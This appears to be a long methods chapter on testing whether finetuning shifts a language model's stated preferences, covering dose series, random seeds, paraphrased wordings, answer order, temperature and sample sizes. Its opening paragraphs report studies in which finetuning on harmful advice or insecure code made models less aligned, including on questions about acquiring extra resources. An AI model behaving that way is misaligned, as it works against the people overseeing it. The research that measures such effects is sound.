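With reasoning off, Qwen's rate of aligned answers on the extra-resources questions was 5 points below the control when the harmful share was 25%, though the interval included zero. The gap was 15 points at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. Llama's rate fell by 19 points at 75%, 27 at 90% and 31 at 100%. This steady increase in the effect is good evidence that the harmful content is responsible, because the general effects of finetuning were present at every share and should not grow with it.

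A series can also reveal a threshold. With reasoning on, the same Qwen finetunes showed no detectable change until the dose reached 90%. The training would have seemed harmless if only a 75% dose had been tested, and testing only 100% would not have shown how much contamination was needed to produce a detectable change.

Thresholds depend on the subject and on what researchers measure. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also held the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o's answers showed mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. An internal feature that they linked to "toxic" characters became more active at 5%, when the model's answers still showed no misalignment. A share of bad examples too small to affect the answers may therefore still change the model internally.

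Another way to vary the dose is to compare models after different amounts of training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during finetuning and compared each version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then widened sharply. The control needs to have the same amount of training at each comparison, or the gap will also reflect the extra steps.

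A series would probably waste the company's money until the full dose has produced a clear effect. If the content's full effect is 4 points and grows evenly with the dose, each step from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% would add about 1 point, which is less than the sampling noise in each comparison.

### One training run is one draw

Finetuning can produce different models with different random seeds, so the model from one training run is one sample of what the same method could have produced.

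Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, published the result of every run, which makes the variation easy to see. They studied how a model learns that "donated the library the books" sounds wrong although "gave the library the books" does not. Their measure is how much more surprising the unusual word order is to the model than the usual one, in bits per word. They finetuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on sentences that made the usual order three times as common for ten verbs, and gave ten control verbs balanced data. The table shows how far the measure moved from before to after training in each of five runs:

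| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order made more common | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.66 | +0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Control verbs | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.03 ± 0.03 |

The lowest result in the first row is far above the highest in the second because the effect is about ten times the standard deviation between runs. Any one of these runs would therefore have shown the right direction. If training had raised the measure by only 0.05 bits on average, with the same variation between runs, about one run in four would have shown a fall.

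The control is less convincing than the agreement between runs. When Guo and colleagues made the two word orders equally common for the ten target verbs, the measure fell by 0.43 bits. The control verbs also received balanced data and started from almost the same level, so it is hard to see why their measure barely changed.

Larger models vary between runs too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of their open models with two seeds and scored alignment from 0 to 10. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure finetunes was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it was 0.33 with one seed and 0.37 in the opposite direction with the other. Three models showed a statistically significant effect with one seed but not the other. Schreiber and Goldstein call these results inconsistent, which can overstate the disagreement. Llama-3.1-70B's weaker result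 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and getting one significant and one non-significant result doesn't prove that the two runs differ.

Kaplan's second runs show how misleading error bars from a single run can be. Llama fell 31 points after harmful advice with the first seed and 25 with the second, a difference within the margins of error. For the internal measurements, choosing different test prompts changed the results by only 1% to 3% of the full effect, but a new seed changed some of them by about 20%. Error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts would make those measurements look far more precise than they are.

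How many finetuning runs researchers need depends on what they want to claim. If the company only wants to know whether the model it is about to release differs from the starting model, one run is enough, because the claim is only about that model. To make a claim about a training method, such as "Finetuning on support transcripts raises the preference for creative tasks," researchers need several finetuned models and several controls. The number of runs then matters more than the number of replies.

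Suppose the stated preference has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, for finetuned models and controls alike. With n runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is

margin = t × 3 × √(2 ÷ n)

where t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

| Runs of each kind | t | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
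| 2 | 4.30 | ±12.9 points |
| 3 | 2.78 | ±6.8 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±2.8 points |

Three runs are common in current work. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues plot three for each of their main GPT-4o finetunes, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three. On the assumptions above, three runs of each kind would be enough to establish a 10-point effect but not a 5-point one. Five is a better minimum for a general claim about a training method, and an effect as small as the company's 4 points needs about ten. Researchers should publish the result of each run, as Guo and colleagues did, because a mean alone doesn't show how much the runs differed.

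With one finetuned model and one control, the company can't tell whether its 4-point difference comes from the transcripts. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, two models trained on identical data would typically differ by about 4 points. Collecting more replies won't help much, because with 2,400 replies the sampling error of each model's score is already only about 1 point. The company would do better to draw fewer replies from each model and use the savings for more training runs, including repeats of the control.

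## Writing several wordings of each question

Every model in the comparison has to answer the same wordings. To see why, suppose the company asks one of its questions in two wordings and knows the exact probability that each model picks A, the creative task, so there is no sampling noise.

| | A before finetuning | A after finetuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
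| Wording 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

If the company used wording 1 before finetuning and wording 2 after it, it would report a rise of 40 points. If it swapped the wordings, it would report a fall of 20 points. Using the same wording both times prevents this error. If finetuning had raised both rows by 10 points, to 40% and 80%, either wording alone would have shown the correct 10-point rise, because the gap between them would have stayed at 40 points.

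In the table, however, the change itself depends on the wording. A company that used only wording 1 would report a large effect, while one that used only wording 2 would report no effect, even though each kept its prompts identical before and after finetuning. Drawing more samples would only make each company more confident in its result. This dependence is called the wording-by-training interaction, and detecting it requires asking the question in several wordings and comparing the change under each.

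In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) argued that it should be standard practice to evaluate language models on many prompts instead of one.

### Producing the paraphrases

Messing lists what must stay constant across wordings: the task, any inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. In the same work, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version changed the answer format by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so Messing excluded that version.

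The company should therefore change only the sentence that asks for the preference, and keep the two task descriptions and the instruction to reply with a single letter exactly as they are. It can write six versions of that sentence and use them for all 40 questions, so it has only six sentences to check instead of 240.

| Wording | What varies |
|---|---|
| Which of these two tasks would you rather do? | Plain question |
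| Name the one of these two tasks that you would rather do. | Syntax (a command) |
| If you could do only one of these two tasks, which would you choose? | Syntax (a conditional) |
| So, which of these do you feel like doing? | Tone (casual) |
| Kindly indicate which of the two tasks below you would prefer to undertake. | Tone (formal) |
| Someone else will take one of these two tasks. Which would you rather keep? | Framing (keeping a task) |

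A language model can quickly produce a longer list. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started from "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and asked a model for ten paraphrases. They did this five times, showing the model the existing list each time to avoid repeats, and ended up with 50 wordings.

Other researchers control the changes more tightly. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses one program to swap in synonyms and another to rearrange sentences based on their grammatical structure, so the two effects can be measured separately. *Say It Another Way* (2025) rewords prompts using a catalogue of minimal linguistic changes. These methods keep the meaning close to the original, but they won't produce a new framing like the one in the last row of the table.

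Paraphrases written by a language model may also be more alike than those written by people. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Brittlebench* that when a model rewrites questions, it standardises the language and so makes them easier for the models being tested. It is worth having people write at least some of the wordings.

### Checking that they ask the same thing

On a test with right answers, a paraphrase is acceptable if the right answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of their altered prompts against this criterion with an AI judge and, for the riskiest changes, three expert annotators. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered prompt kept all the crucial information.

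Preference questions have no right answer, so a workable test of whether two wordings mean the same thing is whether a sensible person could choose A under one and B under the other without changing their mind. If they could, the wordings are not equivalent. For example, "Which would you do first?" is not a good paraphrase of "Which would you rather do?", because many people do the dull job first.

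Several published paraphrases fail it too. Blumer and colleagues used 50 wordings for names, cities and numbers. In one, they asked which item the model "would put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first in the alphabet. In another, they asked which of two numbers has "a greater intrinsic value", which is close to asking which is larger.

Such a wording can look better than the rest because its answers are more consistent. Blumer and colleagues also measured how well each wording's answers fitted a single ranking of the items. For numbers, only 0.2% of the comparisons made with "put first" contradicted the best-fitting ranking, compared with a third of those made with a wording that asked which number the model would "personally fancy". Selecting the most consistent wordings would therefore have kept "put first", even though it measured sorting.

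Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, used a model to write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One author then checked all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected about 7%. The published example shows that a single checker can miss substantial changes in meaning. The original question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase is whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another is whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours generous grants over free tuition could answer no to the question about fees and yes to the one about fairness.

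The company should have two people independently judge each wording before they see any results, and keep only the wordings both accept. This takes a few minutes for six sentences.

### Showing every pair in both orders

Showing each task first for half of the replies can cancel the position bias described earlier. Suppose a model has no preference between the tasks but picks whichever comes first 60% of the time before finetuning and 70% after. If the creative task always comes first, the rate at which the model picks it rises by 10 points. If each task comes first half the time, the model picks the creative task (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50% of the time before finetuning and (70 + 30) ÷ 2 = 50% after.

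Varying the order of the tasks requires no extra replies. The company planned ten replies to each wording of each question, so it can draw five with the creative task first and five with the technical task first.

A model's tendency to choose an option because of its position varies with the material, so a researcher can't measure it once and then correct for it in every question. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed option 82% of the time for names and 63% for numbers. GPT-5 Mini chose the first-listed option about half the time for both, but only 39% of the time for cities.

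A model's habit of favoring an option because of its position also varies with the wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned further toward the first option when the prompt was a command, and a qualifying phrase in the middle of the prompt may have pushed it toward the second. Each wording therefore needs to be tested with the options in both orders. Using one order for three of the wordings and the reverse for the other three would mix the effect of order with the effect of wording.

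Averaging over both orders removes the bias only when the model's preference can still affect its answers. For example, OLMo 2's rates of 89% and 0% in the two orders average to 44.5%, which looks like near-indifference but is almost entirely due to order. The company should publish the rate for each order and treat a question as uninformative if order decides nearly every answer.

### Including wordings unlike the training data

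Finetuning can teach a model a response to particular phrases. Support agents often ask customers whether they would prefer a refund or a replacement, so a question that uses "would you prefer" may trigger patterns from the transcripts that "which do you feel like doing" does not.

An average can hide large differences between wordings. If the changes under the six wordings are 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 points, the average is 10 and the wording hardly matters. If they are 30, 28, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is still 10, but two wordings produce nearly all of it. If those two are the ones that sound like a support chat, the company has learned how its model behaves in support chats but has little evidence of a general change in stated preference.

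In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used separate sets of wordings to guard against this. They studied how a teacher model can pass a preference for an animal to a student model through data that never mention the animal. In their main experiments, they finetuned the teacher on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then generated sequences of numbers, and they trained the student on those.

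A teacher could score high on the 50 training openings just by memorising them, so Tang and colleagues chose which teachers to keep by scoring them on a validation set of 50 new openings. The chosen teachers' validation scores may overstate how well they do on other openings, because they were selected for those scores. The researchers used a further 50 openings, the test set, only to measure the student's preference.

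They also checked for a cruder failure, in which the model becomes more likely to produce the animal's name in every context. They used 20 openings about arithmetic and general knowledge, such as "Two plus two is" and "The capital of France is". The effect on students was much stronger on the preference openings than on the unrelated ones, so training had not simply made "dog" more probable everywhere.

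However, all 150 preference openings are first-person statements that break off just before the animal, so the test set contains only new wordings of the same kind of question. And because the 20 unrelated openings are not about animals, they would miss a model that outputs "dog" whenever a sentence calls for any animal. An opening such as "The animal that gives us wool is the" would detect this.

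The company can adapt both precautions. It should search the transcripts for the key phrases of its six wordings and make sure that at least two or three wordings have no close match there. For the same pairs of tasks, it should also ask some questions that don't involve preference, such as "Which of these tasks has the longer description?" If the finetuned model also picks the limerick more often on these questions, it has become more likely to name the creative option regardless of the question.

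### Dropping a wording only by a rule set beforehand

In the two-wording table, dropping wording 2 doubles the average change from 10 points to 20, and dropping wording 1 reduces it to 0. Anyone who has seen such results can find something awkward about the wording they would prefer to drop.

A safe rule for replacing a wording does not depend on which task the model chooses. For example, the company could replace a wording if more than 10% of the starting model's pilot replies to it contain no answer that the scorer can classify. Once the main run begins, the company keeps every wording. If a wording produces unusable replies only after finetuning, that is an effect of the training, so the company counts those replies as "no answer" and reports the result with and without that wording.

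Rewording a question to stop a model from refusing carries a similar risk. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values. One model, AceGPT-7B, sometimes refused to say how important God was, so they initially asked about "the role of God" instead. That wording hid the refusals and made the question the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, the noise fell and the refusals became visible.

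### How much wording changes stated preferences

The study by Blumer and colleagues is the closest to the company's test, because its questions ask for a choice between two options with no right answer. For each kind of item, they made 200 pairs and presented every pair in both orders under all 50 wordings, which gave 20,000 comparisons per model at temperature 1. They then estimated how much of the variance in the results came from wording:

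| Model | Numbers | Names | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5% | 7.2% | not reported |

The variation between wordings was significantly greater than sampling noise in every cell except Gemini 3 Flash on numbers and names. These shares correspond to a standard deviation between wordings of roughly 3 to 10 points, which is large compared with the 4-point effect of content that the company is trying to detect. Some of the variation must come from wordings that change the question, such as "put first", so a carefully checked set of wordings should vary less.

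Nguyen and Ahmad compared the effect of wording with sampling noise and with the differences between models. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times with different random seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they kept the question the same and wrote 30 versions of the system prompt, the instructions that precede the question. These versions used three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), each with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They added the standard deviations for sampling noise and wording, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers.

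This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, meaning the noise exceeded the typical difference between models. The median was 0.87. But adding standard deviations overstates the total noise when the two sources are independent. Two standard deviations of 0.6 add up to 1.2, whereas the correct total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.85. Some of the 49 ratios would fall below 1 if calculated this way.

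The median ratio differed greatly between models, even within the same family. It was zero for GPT-4o-mini and 1.14 for GPT-4o, which answered under the same procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its reference answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of the 29 other prompts. The standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of these changes were small.

On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts also moved models toward secular and self-expressive values compared with the neutral prompt. Averaging over tones will not cancel a shift that most tones share, so a stated preference always depends on the mix of wordings used.

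Alhetelah and Ahmad report a more reassuring result. They asked five models their 200 questions and the paraphrases at temperature zero, allowing only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. For the three most consistent models, about 90% of the answers to paraphrases matched the most common answer for that question. This figure is inflated for models that give the same answer to nearly every question. If a model answers "Yes" nine times in ten regardless of the question, two of its answers will match 82% of the time by chance.

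Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when perfect. Between the original questions and their paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three most consistent models and only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Because the models answered at temperature zero, these figures reflect how often answers changed but not how far the underlying probabilities moved.

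*Utility Engineering* (2025), which ranks outcomes by how models choose between them, reports high rank correlations between results from different wordings, but wording can still have a large effect. If one wording raised the rate at which a model chose each creative task by 20 points, those tasks would stay in the same order and their rank correlation would be perfect. A stable ranking is good evidence about which tasks a model favours most, but a before-and-after test also needs the rates to be comparable.

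### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the share of variance due to wording range from under 0.5% to about 50%. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers differ on what counts as a change of wording.

Romanou and colleagues give the high figure. For most of the open models they tested, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether an answer was correct. For the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share was above a quarter. The changes included typing errors, split words, stray quotation marks and added personas. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging typing or spacing error lowered models' accuracy by between 6 and 9 points on average. The most damaging paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and every other model's by 1.2 points or less. They ran each version of a prompt only once, so their variance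 figure includes some sampling noise, and they describe it as an upper bound.

Paraphrases can disrupt a model at least as much as typing errors. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work in which models handled typing errors fairly well, and other work in which rephrased instructions caused problems.

The low figure comes from Messing's safety test, in which AI judges rated fixed replies to fixed prompts, and only the wording of the judges' instructions could vary. The figure therefore doesn't suggest that the wording of a preference question is harmless. The judges also rated 94% of the replies as safe, which left little room for wording to matter. A further 12.4% of the variance came from combinations of wording and judge, because rewording the instructions affected some judges differently from others.

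Percentages of variance also depend on what the total includes. Suppose the six wordings in the company's test differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 40 questions differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the overall rate is 50%. Wording then accounts for 1% of the variance of a single reply, because most of that variance is sampling noise. Averaging over all 2,400 replies removes almost all of the sampling noise, so wording accounts for about 28% of the variance of the average. A standard deviation in points is much easier to compare between studies.

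The scoring method can also inflate the apparent effect of prompt wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers phrased in an unexpected way. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied substantially less between templates.

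For a two-option preference test, the results of Blumer and colleagues are the best guide to how far answers are likely to differ between wordings. Nobody finetuned their models between measurements, though, so the results don't show how far the *change* after finetuning differs between wordings. The company needs to know that, and can learn it only from its own before-and-after data.

### When finetuning changes the sensitivity itself

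Training can make a model's answers depend more or less on wording, even if its overall leaning stays the same. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability* (2026) reports evidence of this, and *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, described earlier, was designed to measure this effect.

Suppose the starting model again picks A 30% of the time under wording 1 and 70% under wording 2, and finetuning brings both rates to 50%. Finetuning has removed the gap between the wordings without changing the average. A company that tested only wording 1 would report a 20-point rise in the preference for creative tasks, and one that tested only wording 2 would report a 20-point fall.

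The company can check for this by comparing the spread of the six rates before and after finetuning, and doing the same for the control. If the spread shrinks equally in both, further training of any kind probably explains it. Sampling noise adds to every spread, so the company should use the same number of replies per wording for each model. A narrower spread with the same average means the model answers more consistently across wordings, which is a real effect of training but not a change in its stated preference.

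## Setting the temperature and the number of samples

The company now has 40 questions, each in six wordings, and has to choose a temperature and a number of samples for each model. Too few samples make the result noisy, but the wrong temperature changes the result in a way that more samples won't correct.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

The formula that turns token scores into probabilities is softmax, in which T is the temperature:

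probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of being sampled: A, the creative task, with a score of 2.2, and B, the technical task, with a score of 2.0. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(0.2 ÷ T). At temperature 1 the ratio is 1.22, so A has a probability of 55%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the gap between the scores, and raises A's probability to 60%. At 0.2 it reaches 73%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

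### How temperature zero distorts a change

The table shows how a small change and a large change in the probability of A would look at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% → 52% (+4) | 55% → 95% (+40) |
| 0.5 | 46% → 54% (+8) | 60% → 100% (+40) |
| 0.2 | 40% → 60% (+20) | 73% → 100% (+27) |
| 0 | 0% → 100% (+100) | 100% → 100% (0) |

At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable of two answers, so its reply changes only when the probability of an answer crosses 50%. A 4-point change that crosses 50% therefore looks like a complete reversal, while a 40-point change that stays on one side of 50% doesn't show up.

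Averaging over many questions reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose the starting model's probabilities for the 240 combinations of question and wording are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and finetuning raises each by 4 points. The 16 combinations that began between 46% and 50% will cross 50%, so greedy decoding will show a rise of 16 ÷ 240, or 6.7 points. If none had begun in that range, greedy decoding would show no rise.

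Greedy decoding can also pick the less likely preference when the more likely one is split across several tokens. Suppose a model answers an open question with "limerick" 35% of the time, "poem" 25% and "script" 40%. It gives a creative answer 60% of the time, but its greedy answer is always "script". If finetuning shifts 10 points from "poem" to "limerick", the greedy answer becomes "limerick", even though the model still prefers creative answers at the same 60% rate.

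### Greedy decoding or sampling

Mahajan and colleagues used greedy decoding in their study of stated values to minimize randomness. They argue that their rankings are highly stable across identical runs and therefore reflect the models' real tendencies rather than generation noise. Greedy decoding suits their purpose better than the company's. They needed only the order of the values, not the size of a change, and each value appeared in 150 abstract comparisons, so its share of wins could still vary by degrees. But stable results can still be inaccurate, because greedy decoding records the same win whether the model slightly prefers an option or is nearly certain to choose it.

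Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In Miller's example, each question has a one-token true-or-false answer, and at temperature 1 the probability of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so its variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4.

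| | Variance between questions | Sampling variance of one reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Temperature 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

With one reply per question, greedy decoding is no more precise than sampling, because the total variance is the same. With many replies per question, sampling is much more precise, because averaging can shrink the sampling variance of 1/6 almost to nothing. That leaves a total near 1/12, while the greedy total stays at 1/4 however many times the model answers. Wang, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off when comparing models on a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

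Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score is 2/3. Three quarters of them are above one half, so the greedy score is 3/4.

Greedy decoding also adds noise when two models are compared on the same questions, although using the same questions removes much of the variance between them. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and finetuning raises half of them by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, leaving the average unchanged. The changes in probability have a standard deviation of 5 points. At temperature zero, the measured score changes by 100 points on about one question in twenty and stays the same on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 22 points.

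Choosing between sampling and greedy decoding can reverse a study's conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four models 143 questions from an international survey of values and measured how far their answers were from those of people in several countries. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the distance was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Sampling therefore made the model look about as close to Americans as some Western populations are to each other, while greedy decoding made it look further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers.

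Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear difference between greedy decoding and default temperatures in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which used ten open models to predict how individual people would answer political surveys. The most probable answer may be enough when the goal is to guess each person's response correctly, but a before-and-after test has to measure how probable each answer is.

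Temperature zero is the right choice when people will use the model at that setting, and Miller makes an exception for this case. If the company's support assistant runs at zero, customers see only the top answer, so a move from 48% to 52% changes what they see. An assistant that runs at another temperature, such as 0.3, should be tested at that temperature. To measure more generally how finetuning changed the stated preference, the company should sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered.

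### How many samples are enough

With K replies to each question, the sampling variance falls to 1/K of its original size, while the variance between questions stays the same. In Miller's first example,

total variance per question = 1/12 + (1/6 ÷ K)

| Replies per question (K) | Reduction in total variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 5/9 |
| No limit | 2/3 |

Sampling a second reply to each question achieves half of the possible reduction in variance, and going from four replies to six adds about 6 percentage points to the reduction. Miller's rule is to stop adding replies once the sampling variance divided by K, the number of replies per question, is much smaller than the variance between questions. Here, K must be well above 2 to meet that condition.

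A before-and-after comparison usually needs more replies per question, because the change between two such similar models tends to vary little from question to question. In Wang's data, sampling noise in such comparisons was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two models trained from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), it was about six times as large, so averaging 36 replies per question would have cut the total noise by about three quarters. All of Wang's tests had right answers, so the ratio may differ for preferences.

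Suppose the company's creative-answer rates lie evenly between 20% and 80%, and the effect of finetuning varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring differences between wordings, the standard error of the average change (its typical distance from the true value because of chance) would be:

| Replies per question from each model | Standard error over 40 questions |
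|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 points |
| 60 | 2.1 points |
| 240 | 1.7 points |
| No limit | 1.6 points |

The company plans to collect ten replies to each of six wordings, or 60 replies per question. Quadrupling that number would improve precision only slightly, and the money would be better spent on other parts of the design.

One reply per prompt is too few. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. Variation between a model's replies to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. They warn that a study with one reply per prompt can mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt or the model.

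Those shares probably understate the problem for a before-and-after test. Each originality score was an average over about 48 ideas, which removes some of the noise. The total variance also included large differences between 12 unrelated models, and a starting model and its finetuned version will differ far less. Without the average differences between models, variation between replies would make up about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% in the number of ideas.

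### Reading the probability directly

Reading the probability of a one-token answer, instead of sampling replies, gives the full two-thirds reduction in Miller's example. The company would need 480 readings per model, one for each combination of question, wording and order, instead of 2,400 replies.

The method can detect very small changes. In the study of animal preferences described earlier, Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the next token was the animal's name, then subtracted the corresponding probability for a matched control. In one set of experiments, the teacher and student models had different initial weights and had seen their data in different orders. Among the students that scored higher than every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points. With sampled replies, that gain would mean eight more replies naming the animal per thousand.

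Counting replies is enough to detect large effects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, asked a chat model short questions about its favourite animal and searched the replies for a particular animal's name. The name appeared in 5% of replies with the default system prompt and 98% with one that told the model to love that animal.

Direct reading works well for the small models that Tang and colleagues used, which had no chat training and only completed sentences. Chat models may open with "I'd" or "My answer is", which helps explain the mismatch between first tokens and written answers described earlier. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported this mismatch on opinion-survey questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers on a knowledge test were generally more accurate than first-token probabilities.

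Later evidence also weighs against reading answers from first-token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model. They varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was only 0.27 with first-token probabilities. It rose to 0.74 when the software restricted the reply to a valid option, and to 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving models questionnaires, also advises against token probabilities. Both papers are about using models to imitate human respondents, but such low agreement would also be a problem in a preference test.

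Restricting the vocabulary creates a different risk, because it can hide a drop in how often the model chooses either option. Suppose the starting model gives A 30%, B 20% and all other tokens 50%, and finetuning changes these to 6%, 4% and 90%. If the software allows only A and B, it reports 60% for A both times, even though the combined probability of A and B fell from 50% to 10%. The company should add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and report how much probability falls outside the two options.

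Some providers don't report a probability for every token. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have no reported probability.

With a model that reasons first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might produce:

probability of A = sum over all reasoning texts of (probability of the text × probability of A after that text)

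The software can read the probability of A at the end of one reasoning text, but this removes only the noise from sampling the final answer. Another reasoning text might lead to B, so the company would still have to sample many of them. Ahnert and colleagues used this method on reasoning models, reading probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, and got more invalid answers than from other models.

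### Top-p, top-k and default settings

Two other settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

Top-p can distort a preference even at temperature 1. With two options and p set to 0.9, the model picks an option with a probability of 88% exactly that often, because it takes both options to reach the 90% cutoff. An option at 92% reaches the cutoff alone, so the model picks it every time, and a 4-point rise looks like a 12-point rise. Lower temperatures make this worse. Libovický sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. If the software applies the temperature first, the model will always pick any option whose original probability is above about 82%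 in a two-option question.

Setting temperature to 0 or top-p close to 0 turns sampling into greedy decoding. Mahajan and colleagues set temperature to 0 and top-p to 0.01, using 0.01 because some providers don't accept a top-p of 0. The most probable token nearly always has a probability above 1%, so a top-p of 0.01 excludes all the others.

Sampling settings left blank take default values, which differ between providers and models. Haase and colleagues used the defaults to match what ordinary users see, and acknowledge that the differences they measured between models therefore include the effects of different settings. Open models often come with a file of recommended sampling settings, which some software loads automatically. If the finetuned copy lacks that file, the models may answer under different settings before and after finetuning, which could look like an effect of the finetuning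 itself.

Many published studies don't report enough to rule this out. Libovický lists 25 studies that gave surveys to models and marks the sampling method as uncertain or unspecified in eight. Seven of the 25 drew only one random reply. The company should set temperature and top-p to 1, turn off top-k, and record all three settings, along with the limit on reply length, any penalty for repeated words, and the software version.

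### Why temperature zero doesn't always repeat

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different replies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078.

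*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" ranked first, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

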